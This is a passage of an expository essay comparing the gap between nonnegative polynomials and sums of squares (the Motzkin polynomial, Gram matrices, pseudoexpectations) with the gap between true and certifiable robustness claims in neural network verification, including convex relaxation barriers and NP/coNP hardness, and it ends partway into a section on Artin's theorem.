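# Nonnegative polynomials, sums of squares, and the gap between true and certifiable safety properties of AI systems

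## Hilbert's theorem and what a certificate is

A polynomial with real coefficients is nonnegative if its value is at least zero at every real point. It is a sum of squares if it equals g₁² + g₂² + … + gₖ² for some real polynomials g₁, …, gₖ. Every sum of squares is nonnegative because the square of a real number is never negative, but David Hilbert proved in 1888 that some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. A computer can search for a sum of squares fairly quickly, whereas nobody knows a quick general method for deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative. Engineers therefore test whether a polynomial is a sum of squares instead of whether it is nonnegative, and this test misses some nonnegative polynomials.

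Evaluators of AI systems also use easier tests in place of exact ones. For example, an exact check that no slight alteration of an image can change a classifier's answer usually takes too much computation. Faster tests prove some true claims of this kind and leave others unproven. How closely this resembles Hilbert's theorem depends on what each kind of test can prove, and the polynomial case is easier to understand completely.

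A certificate is an object that guarantees a claim and is quick to check. For example, writing x² − 4x + 5 as (x − 2)² + 1 proves that the polynomial is never less than 1, because a square is never negative. Anyone can confirm that the two expressions are equal by multiplying out the square. A certificate may be hard to find, but the person checking it need not trust the person who found it.

### Hilbert's three cases

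The question arose at a thesis defence. Hermann Minkowski was 21 when he defended his doctorate at the University of Königsberg in 1885, with Hilbert as an official opponent. Minkowski expressed the opinion there that some real polynomials are nonnegative everywhere and still not sums of squares. Hilbert said later, in a memorial address, that Minkowski had convinced him, as Schmüdgen recounts in *Around Hilbert's 17th Problem* (2012). Minkowski never published the idea. Three years after the defence Hilbert published a proof, and with it a complete list of the cases in which the two notions agree. Every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares for

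- polynomials in one variable, of any degree;
- polynomials of degree two, in any number of variables;
- polynomials of degree four in two variables.

For every other combination of even degree and number of variables, at least one nonnegative polynomial is not a sum of squares. (Odd degrees drop out, since a polynomial of odd degree takes negative values somewhere.)

The first two cases are easy. In one variable, the real roots of a nonnegative polynomial have even multiplicity and the complex roots come in conjugate pairs, so the polynomial factors as (a + ib)(a − ib) = a² + b² for real polynomials a and b. In degree two, repeatedly completing the square gives a sum of squares. The case of two variables and degree four is much harder.

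Many authors state the theorem for forms, which are polynomials whose terms all have the same degree, and this raises the count of variables by one. To turn a polynomial p of degree d into a form, one adds a variable x₀ and multiplies each term by the power of x₀ that brings its degree to d. This changes neither nonnegativity nor the existence of a sum of squares, as Blekherman and Wesner explain in *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares*. For forms, Hilbert's cases are therefore two variables, degree two, and three variables with degree four. Illmer and Netzer (2026) give this version in *On the Topology of the Set of Nonnegative Forms*, and it agrees with the list above once the extra variable is counted. Without the extra variable, the smallest cases in which some nonnegative polynomial is not a sum of squares are degree six in two variables and degree four in three,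 and all larger cases inherit a failure from one of these.

Hilbert's proof that some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares gave no explicit example. *Sums of Squares* (Blekherman, Sinn and colleagues, 2021) sketches the idea. Two suitably chosen cubic curves in the plane cross at nine real points, and any cubic that passes through eight of them must also pass through the ninth. The values a cubic polynomial takes at the nine points therefore satisfy a linear relation. This relation restricts the values a sum of squares of cubics can take there, and Hilbert used the restriction to separate the sums of squares from the nonnegative polynomials of degree six. Theodore Motzkin published the first explicit example almost eighty years later, in 1967. According to Blekherman and Wesner, he did not know he had answered an open question until the mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd, who had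 been in the audience when he described his construction, told him.

### The Motzkin polynomial

Motzkin's example is

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

To see that it is nonnegative, apply the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: the average of three nonnegative numbers is at least the cube root of their product. Use the numbers x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1. Their product is x⁶y⁶, whose cube root is x²y², so

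(x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1) / 3 ≥ x²y².

Multiplying by three and moving everything to the left gives M ≥ 0. Equality holds only when the three numbers are equal, which means x² = y² = 1. So M is zero at the four points (±1, ±1) and positive everywhere else.

Adding a positive constant to M removes its four zeros, but the result is still not a sum of squares, so the zeros are not the obstruction. Suppose, for contradiction, that M + c = f₁² + … + fₖ² for some constant c ≥ 0 and real polynomials fⱼ.

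First, each fⱼ has degree at most three. M + c has degree six, and the highest-degree parts of the squares cannot cancel because they are themselves squares.

Next, look at the x-axis. Putting y = 0 leaves M(x, 0) + c = 1 + c, a constant. Each fⱼ(x, 0)² is nonnegative and their sum is 1 + c, so each fⱼ(x, 0) stays bounded along the entire line. A polynomial that stays bounded on the whole real line is constant. Hence no fⱼ contains x, x² or x³. The same argument on the y-axis removes y, y² and y³. Of the ten monomials of degree at most three, four survive:

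fⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼxy + dⱼx²y + eⱼxy².

The coefficients of x²y² on the two sides must be equal. On the right, the only product of two surviving monomials that gives x²y² is xy times xy, so the coefficient is b₁² + … + bₖ², which is at least zero. On the left, it is −3 for every c. This is a contradiction, so neither M nor M + c is a sum of squares.

Schmüdgen gives the argument for M. Chaturvedi (2026), in *No Finite NPA Level Characterizes the Complete Quantum Set*, needed the stronger version with the constant to show that a standard sequence of sum-of-squares tests in quantum physics is not exact at any finite stage. The polynomial M + 1000 is at least 1000 at every point of the plane, yet the sum-of-squares test still fails on it. The proof uses points arbitrarily far out on the axes, so it does not carry over as it stands to a bounded region.

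### The Gram matrix test

A computer looks for a way to write a polynomial f as a sum of squares by searching for a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix Q with vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Suppose f has n variables and degree 2d, and let z be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. Then f is a sum of squares exactly when f = zᵀQz for some positive semidefinite Q, called a Gram matrix of f.

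The proof is short in both directions. If f is a sum of squares of polynomials p₁, …, pₖ, then each pⱼ is a linear combination aⱼᵀz of the monomials in z, so f = zᵀQz with Q = a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₖaₖᵀ, which is positive semidefinite. Conversely, if f = zᵀQz and Q is positive semidefinite, then Q factors as LᵀL, so f is the squared length of the vector Lz, which is the sum of the squares of its polynomial entries.

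Parrilo and Lall (2003), in *Sum of Squares*, work through the example

f = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

All its terms have degree four, so z needs only the monomials x², y² and xy. Expanding zᵀQz and matching coefficients with f yields five linear equations in the six entries of Q:

q₁₁ = 2, q₂₂ = 5, 2q₁₃ = 2, 2q₂₃ = 0, q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1.

One number remains free, because x²y² arises in two ways, as x² times y² and as xy times xy. Call it t = q₁₂, so that q₃₃ = −1 − 2t. The choice t = 0 puts −1 on the diagonal of Q, and a positive semidefinite matrix has no negative diagonal entry. That choice fails although f is a perfectly good sum of squares. The determinant of Q is (t + 3)(2t² − 5t − 5), and working out the remaining conditions shows that Q is positive semidefinite for t between −3 and about −0.766. At t = −3 the matrix has rows (2, −3, 1), (−3, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), and factoring it gives

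f = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

A sceptic can multiply this out on paper without knowing anything about matrices.

A person can do the search by hand when there is one free number, but thousands require semidefinite programming, which minimizes a linear function of a matrix's entries, subject to linear equations and the condition that the matrix be positive semidefinite. It generalizes linear programming, and good solvers exist. Blekherman and Wesner warn that the standard solvers struggle with large matrices, and the matrix grows fast. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, it has (n + d choose d) rows, one for each monomial of degree at most d. A polynomial of degree four in ten variables needs 66 rows, and one of degree six in a hundred variables needs 176,851 unless it has special structure to exploit.

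### When the solver finds no decomposition

For M, the list z has ten monomials, and the solver finds the program infeasible, meaning that no positive semidefinite Q satisfies the equations. Infeasibility can also have a certificate, as Guo, Kaltofen and Zhi explain in *Certificates of Impossibility of Hilbert-Artin Representations of a Given Degree* (2012), using the Farkas lemma from optimization theory. For sums of squares, the certificate is a rule L that assigns a number to every monomial and extends to polynomials by adding up terms. L must give every square a value of at least zero and the polynomial under test a negative value. The polynomial then cannot be a sum of squares, because the values of the squares would add up to a nonnegative number.

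Here is one for M, small enough to check by hand:

| Monomial | 1 | x², y² | x²y² | x⁴, y⁴ | x⁴y², x²y⁴ | x⁶, y⁶ | any with an odd exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under L | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | 7 | 1 | 150 | 0 |

Then L(M) = 1 + 1 − 3·(4/3) + 1 = −1. To confirm that L(q²) ≥ 0 for every q of degree at most three, we sort the ten monomials by whether their exponents of x and y are odd or even. The groups are {1, x², y²}, {x, x³, xy²}, {y, y³, x²y} and {xy}. L is zero on any product of monomials from different groups, so we only need to check that one small matrix for each group is positive semidefinite. The matrix for {x, x³, xy²} has rows (2, 7, 4/3), (7, 150, 1) and (4/3, 1, 1), and its determinant is 1. It is positive semidefinite, as are the other three.

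The numbers in the table resemble averages of x², x⁴y² and so on over random points in the plane, because they satisfy the same conditions on squares. But no set of real points has these averages, since the average of M over real points cannot be negative. Specialists call such an L a pseudoexpectation. An example in *Documentation and examples on using Sum of Squares solvers*, for the Python package SumOfSquares.py, computes one that also gives M the value −1.

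The solver is correct that M is not a sum of squares, but this does not determine whether M is nonnegative. The solver also reports infeasibility for M − 1/10, to which the same L gives the value −1.1, even though M is nonnegative and M − 1/10 equals −1/10 at (1, 1). To show that a polynomial is negative somewhere, one has to produce a point where it is negative.

### Sound, complete and tractable

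A proof method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true claim of the kind it handles. It is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

The sum-of-squares test is sound, but outside Hilbert's three cases it is not complete. For polynomials of a fixed degree it is also tractable, because the matrix grows only polynomially with the number of variables and semidefinite programs take polynomial time under suitable hypotheses. Other methods are both sound and complete. Parrilo and Lall point out that the nonnegativity of a polynomial is decidable, by algorithms that are very powerful but scale badly.

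Almost certainly, no algorithm can have all three properties. Deciding nonnegativity is NP-hard from degree four on, as the number of variables grows, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Farina (2025), in *Polynomial optimization*, derives this from the NP-hardness of deciding whether a matrix is copositive. A symmetric matrix A is copositive if zᵀAz ≥ 0 for every vector z without negative entries. Replacing each zᵢ with xᵢ² gives a polynomial of degree four in the xᵢ that is nonnegative exactly when A is copositive, so a fast test for nonnegativity would also be a fast test for copositivity. Of the three properties, users of sums of squares give up completeness.

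A method's certificate class is the set of certificates it can produce, and its certification gap is the set of true claims that have no certificate in that class. M lies in the gap when the certificates are sums of squares of polynomials. There is no gap when they are sums of squares of rational functions (quotients of polynomials), because Emil Artin proved in 1927 that every nonnegative polynomial can be written as such a sum.

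The test also yields numbers. To bound the minimum of f from below, look for the largest γ such that f − γ is a sum of squares. This is a relaxation, an easier problem that admits everything the original admits and possibly more, so a bound proved for it holds for the original too. The bound may be exact. Parrilo and Lall apply it to

4x² − (21/10)x⁴ + (1/3)x⁶ + xy − 4y² + 4y⁴,

a polynomial with many local minima, and get −1.0316, which is the true minimum. This polynomial has two variables and degree six, just like M, so Hilbert's theorem promised nothing. For M the same procedure returns no bound whatever, since M + c is not a sum of squares for any c, while the true minimum is zero.

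### A safety claim as an inequality

The best-studied safety claim about a learned system concerns a classifier under small perturbations. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, set it up in the usual way. A neural network f takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score for each class; its answer is the class with the highest score. Fix an input x₀ with correct class y, and a size ε. The allowed inputs form a set B of all points within distance ε of x₀. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, B is a box. For each wrong class k put μₖ(x) = f_y(x) − fₖ(x), and let μ(x) be the smallest of these differences. The claim that no allowed perturbation changes the answer becomes

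μ(x) ≥ 0 for every x in B.

The margin of the claim is the smallest value of μ over B. Troxell and colleagues require the margin to be strictly positive, which rules out ties between classes. If the condition is only that the margin is ≥ 0, a tie counts as a pass.

In some networks the nonlinear steps are polynomials, such as squares, so each μₖ is a polynomial and the safety claim is a question about nonnegative polynomials on a box instead of the whole space. Most networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a number t by max(t, 0). Their margin function is piecewise linear and not a polynomial, but the inequality has the same form. Other claims also take this form if they have an explicit function, an explicit set of inputs, and a number that measures how far the desired behaviour is from failing. Perturbation robustness is only the most famous example, according to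 *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

A program that tries to prove such claims is a verifier. Verifiers typically compute a lower bound on the margin, and if the bound is positive they have a proof. The cheapest way to get one, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), is interval bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. A small case shows what it can miss. Suppose some quantity s inside a network ranges over the interval from −1 to 1 as x ranges over B, and that the margin function is

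μ = 0.2 + max(s + 0.5, 0) − max(s − 0.5, 0).

Since s + 0.5 is always larger than s − 0.5, the difference of the two ReLU terms is never negative, so μ is at least 0.2 and the claim is true with a margin. Interval propagation, however, keeps only the range of each term, which is 0 to 1.5 for the first and 0 to 0.5 for the second. Combining the worst end of each range gives a lower bound of 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is too low to prove the claim. No value of s makes the first term 0 and the second 0.5 at once, but the method can't rule this out because it discards the fact that both terms depend on the same s.

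The usual fix is branch and bound, which splits the inputs into cases and bounds each one separately. For s between −1 and −0.5, both terms are zero. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the second term is zero and the first is at least zero. Above 0.5, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 0.5. The bound on μ is at least 0.2 in all three cases, so the same crude arithmetic that failed on the undivided interval now proves the claim.

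Branch and bound makes a verifier complete, at least in exact arithmetic, but it can take a long time. Complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular network types, and *FAME* (2026) contrasts exact methods, which do not scale to large networks, with approximate ones, which typically run in polynomial time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that hard properties often remain infeasible to verify within a reasonable compute budget, even though complete verifiers have become considerably more efficient. Troxell and colleagues tested verifiers on networks whose robustness they had already established by mathematical argument. On one family, image networks with many pairs of ReLU terms like the pair above, the best of five leading verifiers returned the right answer on 36 of 46 instances, with ten minutes allowed for each.

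Usually nobody has such an answer key. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) gives a name to the set of inputs that are truly robust but that an incomplete verifier fails to certify, and notes that this set is unobservable in practice. The verifier's output does not distinguish these inputs from ones an attacker could exploit.

### True, provable, provable in a class, cheap to prove

Discussions of proofs about AI systems often slide between four statements:

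1. The claim is true.
2. The claim has some proof.
3. The claim has a proof in a given certificate class.
4. Someone can find such a proof cheaply.

Each statement follows from the one below it, and none of the steps in the other direction is automatic.

In the examples so far, every true property has some proof. Decision methods eventually settle every polynomial inequality, and complete verifiers do the same for ReLU networks on a box. The gap for M appears when certificates are restricted to sums of squares of polynomials. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means proves in three lines that M is nonnegative, but no sum-of-squares certificate exists. Searching over polynomials of higher degree does not help, because squares of polynomials of degree above three cannot add up to a polynomial of degree six.

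For problems of moderate size, solving one semidefinite program is generally enough to determine whether a sum-of-squares proof exists and to find it. Branch and bound can take too long to find a proof that exists. If a network contains twenty pairs of ReLU terms like the one above, each with its own s, a verifier that splits every pair into its three cases has 3²⁰ combinations to check, or about 3.5 billion. It may never finish in practice, although a person who notices that each pair is nonnegative can prove the claim in one line. With enough computing time, the verifier would eventually finish the proof, whereas M is not a sum of squares, so no amount of computing time will write it as one.

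## The view that evaluators should expect true safety claims without certificates

The Motzkin polynomial is nonnegative, yet it has no sum-of-squares certificate. On one view, evaluators of learned systems should likewise expect some safety claims that are true but that no practical method can prove. The case for this view rests partly on how neural network verifiers work and partly on complexity theory, which limits every verifier.

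### The triangle relaxation

Interval propagation keeps only the range of each ReLU term. A better method also keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose a unit computes y = max(x, 0), and earlier calculations show that x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The possible pairs (x, y) form a bent line. The triangle relaxation replaces the bent line with the triangle around it:

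y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For x between −1 and 1, the last condition is y ≤ (x + 1)/2. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the bent line. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. All three conditions are linear, so finding the worst output they allow is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

The earlier example was μ = 0.2 + max(s + 0.5, 0) − max(s − 0.5, 0), with s between −1 and 1. In the triangle relaxation, the second ReLU term is at most (s + 1)/4, and the first is at least 0 and at least s + 0.5. The smallest μ under these bounds is 0.075, at s = −0.5. This is enough to prove the claim, which interval propagation could not do with its bound of −0.3. The triangle bound is still below the true minimum of 0.2.

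The triangle relaxation does worse on networks that compute the maximum of two numbers. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the network x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0) computes their maximum and never exceeds 1. The relaxation lets the ReLU term be as large as (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5, reached when both inputs are 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two inputs gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box.

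Experiments had already shown this limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of fast verifiers, which relax each nonlinear step separately, cannot beat the best relaxation of this type. For ReLU units, that is the triangle relaxation. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute this best bound for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. The smallest perturbation that an attack found to change a network's answer was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest one the relaxation could prove harmless. Weak attacks could explain part of this gap. But in some cases an exact solver could compute the true error rate under attack, and the best relaxation's bound was little closer to that rate than the bound from a relaxation that needs less computation.

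This "convex relaxation barrier" applied only to methods that relax each nonlinear step as a function of a single number. A year later, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame it with a tighter relaxation that considers a unit's inputs jointly. It remained possible that a strong enough relaxation would face no barrier.

### A point that no input reaches

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, ruled this out. They considered the strongest relaxation that works layer by layer. It treats all the units in a layer jointly and keeps the convex hull of their possible values, meaning the smallest convex set that contains them. Computing this is already very expensive for large networks. It still gives wrong bounds for a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

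u₁ = max(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0)

u₂ = max(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5, 0)

f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

(The absolute values are also ReLU terms, since |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0).)

The true minimum of f is 1. The two expressions inside the maxima sum to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If both are positive, then u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, so f = 2 − (u₁ + u₂) ≥ 1. If either is zero or negative, the corresponding u is 0 and contributes |0 − 1| = 1 to f, so f is again at least 1. The input (−1, 0) gives u = (0.5, 0.5) and f = 1.

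The relaxation cannot find this. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). Any convex set that contains these two points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f = 0. No input produces u = (1, 1), but the relaxation has to allow it.

The later layers cannot remove the point either, because a layerwise relaxation only imposes conditions between neighbouring layers. To be sound, its conditions on the later layers must allow every value of u that the earlier ones allow. The lower bound on f is therefore at most 0. The claim that f ≥ 1/2 for all allowed inputs is true with a margin of 1/2, but no layerwise convex relaxation can prove it.

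The point (1, 1) satisfies every condition a layerwise relaxation can impose, although no input produces it. The pseudoexpectation L played the same role for the Motzkin polynomial. Both methods replace the true set of possibilities with a larger convex set, and the claim fails only in the part they added. This shared cause of failure is the strongest point in favour of the comparison.

A wide margin does not help in either case. Adding 1,000 to the Motzkin polynomial does not make it a sum of squares. For networks, Mao and colleagues proved that for every number T and every input region (a convex polytope with more than one point), some ReLU network has a layerwise lower bound at least T below its true minimum. An example with one input s shows why. As s goes from −1 to 1, the point (u₁, u₂) = (max(s + 1, 0), max(s, 0)) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). Let the output be 2T|u₁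 − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 1/2|, which is at least T everywhere on this path. The layerwise bound can be no higher than 0, because the convex relaxation also includes the midpoint of the two ends, (1, 1/2), where the output is 0.

Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error large here, but it also makes the true minimum large. The theorem alone therefore has little bearing on networks whose outputs stay within a fixed range. Mao and colleagues address this with a second theorem, on relative error. They prove that the interval of outputs the relaxation allows can be arbitrarily many times longer than the interval of outputs that actually occur.

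Any relaxation that treats all the layers of the two-input network jointly gets its minimum right. But for every fraction α below 1, a relaxation that treats only that fraction of the layers jointly still has an arbitrarily large error on some network. The proof inserts extra layers between the part that computes u and the part that computes f. These layers only copy their input, so the function stays the same. With enough of them, no group of layers that the relaxation treats jointly reaches from one part to the other. The error is sure to vanish only when the relaxation treats the entire network jointly, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that computing such a relaxation is no easier than solving the original problem. The limit also holds for common smooth activations such as the logistic sigmoid. Mao and colleagues call it the universal convex barrier, and the proof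 checker Lean has verified their proofs.

The barrier applies only to relaxations used alone, and verifiers that also split the input into cases can avoid it. It also depends on how a network is written, not only on the function it computes. For example, the network max(x, 0) − max(x, 0) always outputs 0, but for x from −1 to 1 the triangle relaxation proves only that the output lies between −1/2 and 1/2. By contrast, whether a polynomial is a sum of squares does not depend on how it is written.

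### Hardness beyond any one method

Complexity theory gives a reason, independent of convexity, to expect true claims without certificates. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate whose length and checking time are at most polynomial in the size of the problem. It is in P if a computer can find the answer in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

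For polynomials, the hardness result goes back to *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming* (1987), in which Murty and Kabadi proved that checking whether an integer matrix is not copositive is NP-complete. The substitution of squares described in the previous section extends the hardness to polynomials of degree four, which *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (2010) calls a direct consequence. Murty and Kabadi's proof started from the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. That problem is hard only when the numbers are very large, so their result left open whether polynomials with modest coefficients were also hard. Later proofs showed that they are by starting from a graph problem that involves no large numbers, as *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial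 Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) explains.

For ReLU networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input leads to an output with a given linear property, such as a violation of a safety requirement. They started from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0, and compute "not x" as 1 − x. If the three parts of a clause have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, then

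1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one part is true and 0 when none is. A network can compute this for each of n clauses and add the results. The total is n exactly when the choice satisfies the whole formula. Anyone who could quickly decide whether some input gives the total n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

Inputs to a network can be fractions, however, and setting every variable to 1/2 makes each clause come out as 1, so every formula would look satisfiable. To exclude fractions, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each variable x, with a small ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 1/2 gives 0, which passes. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes this, because for x between 0 and 1 and ε < 1/2, the result equals ε only at x = 0 and x = 1.

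Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them, so the theorem stands. The half showing that the problem is in NP requires every positive case to have an input that is short to write down. Katz and colleagues did not rule out that such an input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange observed that fixing the linear piece on which each unit operates makes the whole network linear. The problem then becomes a linear program, and a linear program with a solution has a short one. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

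Restricting the number of inputs does not remove the difficulty either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) converts any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four units in each layer. The network's output is at least 1/2 for every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Verifying shallow networks with few inputs is also difficult, though in a weaker sense. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) rules out, under standard assumptions, any algorithm for this task whose running time is a factor that depends only on the number of inputs multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the network's size.

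### Short certificates and NP versus coNP

If P and NP differ, these results mean that no verifier for ReLU networks is sound, complete and tractable. Every true claim could still have a short proof that is hard to find, but a further argument makes this unlikely.

A false safety claim is easy to refute once someone has found an input that violates it, because anyone can run the network on that input. A claim is true when no such input exists, and it is not obvious what short certificate could show that. Deciding whether a safety claim about a ReLU network is true is in coNP, the class of problems in which every no answer has a short certificate. The problem is also coNP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as everything else in coNP. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), this is the problem that complete verifiers solve.

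Suppose there were a certificate format for safety claims in which every true claim has a certificate of polynomial length, no false claim has one, and a computer can check certificates in polynomial time. The method of *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* converts any unsatisfiable formula into a network whose output is always at least 1/2. The claim that the output has this lower bound would then have a short certificate, which would also prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas would make NP equal to coNP.

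So if NP and coNP differ, every sound and quickly checkable format leaves some true claims without a certificate of polynomial length. This applies to branch-and-bound logs, to proofs in any formal system whose proofs a computer can check quickly, and to Artin's sums of squares of rational functions. Every nonnegative polynomial has a certificate of Artin's kind, but for any fixed polynomial bound on length, some nonnegative polynomials of degree four would have only certificates that exceed it.

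*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* also proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose smallest output is 0 from networks whose smallest output is a large number that grows in proportion to the number of clauses. By the same reasoning, even some claims that hold with a wide margin have no short certificate if NP and coNP differ.

Both questions about complexity classes are still open. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, described P versus NP as now the biggest open problem in mathematics. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that P and NP differ, so while P versus NP remains open, nobody has such a proof. Nobody has shown that NP and coNP are equal either, and most complexity theorists expect that they are not.

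The conclusion is that each format misses some true claims, though different formats may miss different ones. An evaluator who settles on one format, however powerful, should therefore expect some true claims to have no certificate in it. The argument does not identify any claim that lacks a certificate in every format, since any single true claim has a short certificate in some format, if only one that takes the claim as an axiom.

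### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI alignment in general. The paper gives every system an alignment score between 0 and 1 and calls a system aligned if its score is high enough. A verifier labels a system "aligned" or "unaligned". Under Agarwal's trilemma, a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three.

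Two theorems support this view. The first, the "semantic barrier", is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For ReLU networks, the proof uses the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues and assumes that P and NP differ. For architectures that can simulate any computer program, Agarwal uses undecidability instead. The second theorem, the "statistical barrier", is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete.

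Logically, both theorems have the same conclusion, that no verifier has all three properties. The second adds something only if its proof works without assuming that P and NP differ. Agarwal believes it does, and argues that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP.

The proof starts from the fact that a tractable verifier has time to test a system on only finitely many inputs. For any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and an unaligned one that behave identically on all of them. The verifier therefore gives both the same answer. If it certifies both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete.

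This would be right for a verifier that sees only a system's answers to test inputs. But under Agarwal's definition, the verifier receives the system itself, and running time is measured by how many parameters the system has. A verifier that can read the parameters may be able to tell two systems apart even if they answer every test identically.

The paper's own example shows the mistake. A system with parameter θ between 0 and 1 outputs 1 for inputs x > θ and 0 otherwise, and it is aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. Agarwal compares an aligned system, with θ = 0.04, to a misaligned one, with θ = 0.06. They differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so tests on other inputs cannot tell them apart. But a verifier that can read θ is sound and complete if it simply compares θ with 0.05, which takes a single step.

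Even a verifier restricted to testing does well here. The boundary is known to be 0.05, so the verifier can test the input 0.05, where the answer is 1 exactly when θ < 0.05. It wrongly rejects only the system with θ = 0.05. Agarwal derives a much larger failure, in which a verifier with n tests misses an interval of aligned systems of length at least 1/(2(n + 1)). But that derivation moves the boundary after the verifier has chosen its tests, which amounts to assuming that the verifier lacks the definition of alignment.

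The claim about P and NP fails for the same reason. If P equalled NP, coNP would also equal P, and a fast verifier for ReLU networks on a box could be both sound and complete. Agarwal assumes that such a verifier exists and then concludes that it is not complete.

The paper also reports an experiment in which Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at or above 0.5 on a square. Interval propagation certified this on boxes covering up to 49 percent of the square, but on the whole square it gave a lower bound of only 0.0002 on the output. Agarwal says this measures the gap that the statistical theorem predicts, but interval propagation works from the weights and tests no inputs, so the theorem's proof does not apply to it. The network was also only 95 percent accurate on a grid of points, and the property may be false on the full square. A complete verifier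 could determine whether it holds, since 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions and the network is linear on each.

Outside evaluators often can only query a system, and Agarwal's proof is right that finitely many tests cannot establish how it behaves on all other inputs. This statistical barrier disappears when evaluators have access to the weights. The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, but only because verification is computationally hard.

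True claims without certificates therefore exist for every convex relaxation that covers less than the whole network and, if NP and coNP differ, for every certificate format. The proofs use networks that mathematicians built to be hard to verify. Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete, but in the same paper they also proved several properties of real networks. Those networks came from a family of 45, each with 300 ReLU units, built as an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The hardness results do not determine how many of the true claims that evaluators care about lack certificates, or which ones.

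## The view that stronger certificates close the gap

The Motzkin polynomial M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is nonnegative but not a sum of squares of polynomials. According to a second view of the comparison, a certificate is usually missing because the search covered too small a class of certificates, and a larger class will contain one. The mathematical case for this view starts with the positive answer to a question Hilbert asked in 1900.

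### Multiplying by a sum of squares

In his seventeenth problem, Hilbert asked whether every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares of rational functions. Artin proved in 1927 that it is. An equivalent form of his theorem is easier to compute with. For every nonnegative polynomial p, there is a nonzero sum of squares q such that pq is also a sum of squares. This implies the original form because p = (pq)·q/q². The numerator is a product of two sums of squares, which is again a sum of squares because a²b² = (ab)², so p is a sum of squares of fractions with denominator q.

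For M, the multiplier x² + y² is enough. Ahmadi, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Disjunctive Sum of Squares*, give the identity

(x² + y²)M = x²(1 − y²)² + y²(1 − x²)² + x²y²(x² + y² − 2)².

Multiplying out the left side gives

x⁶y² + 2x⁴y⁴ + x²y⁶ − 3x⁴y² − 3x²y⁴ + x² + y².

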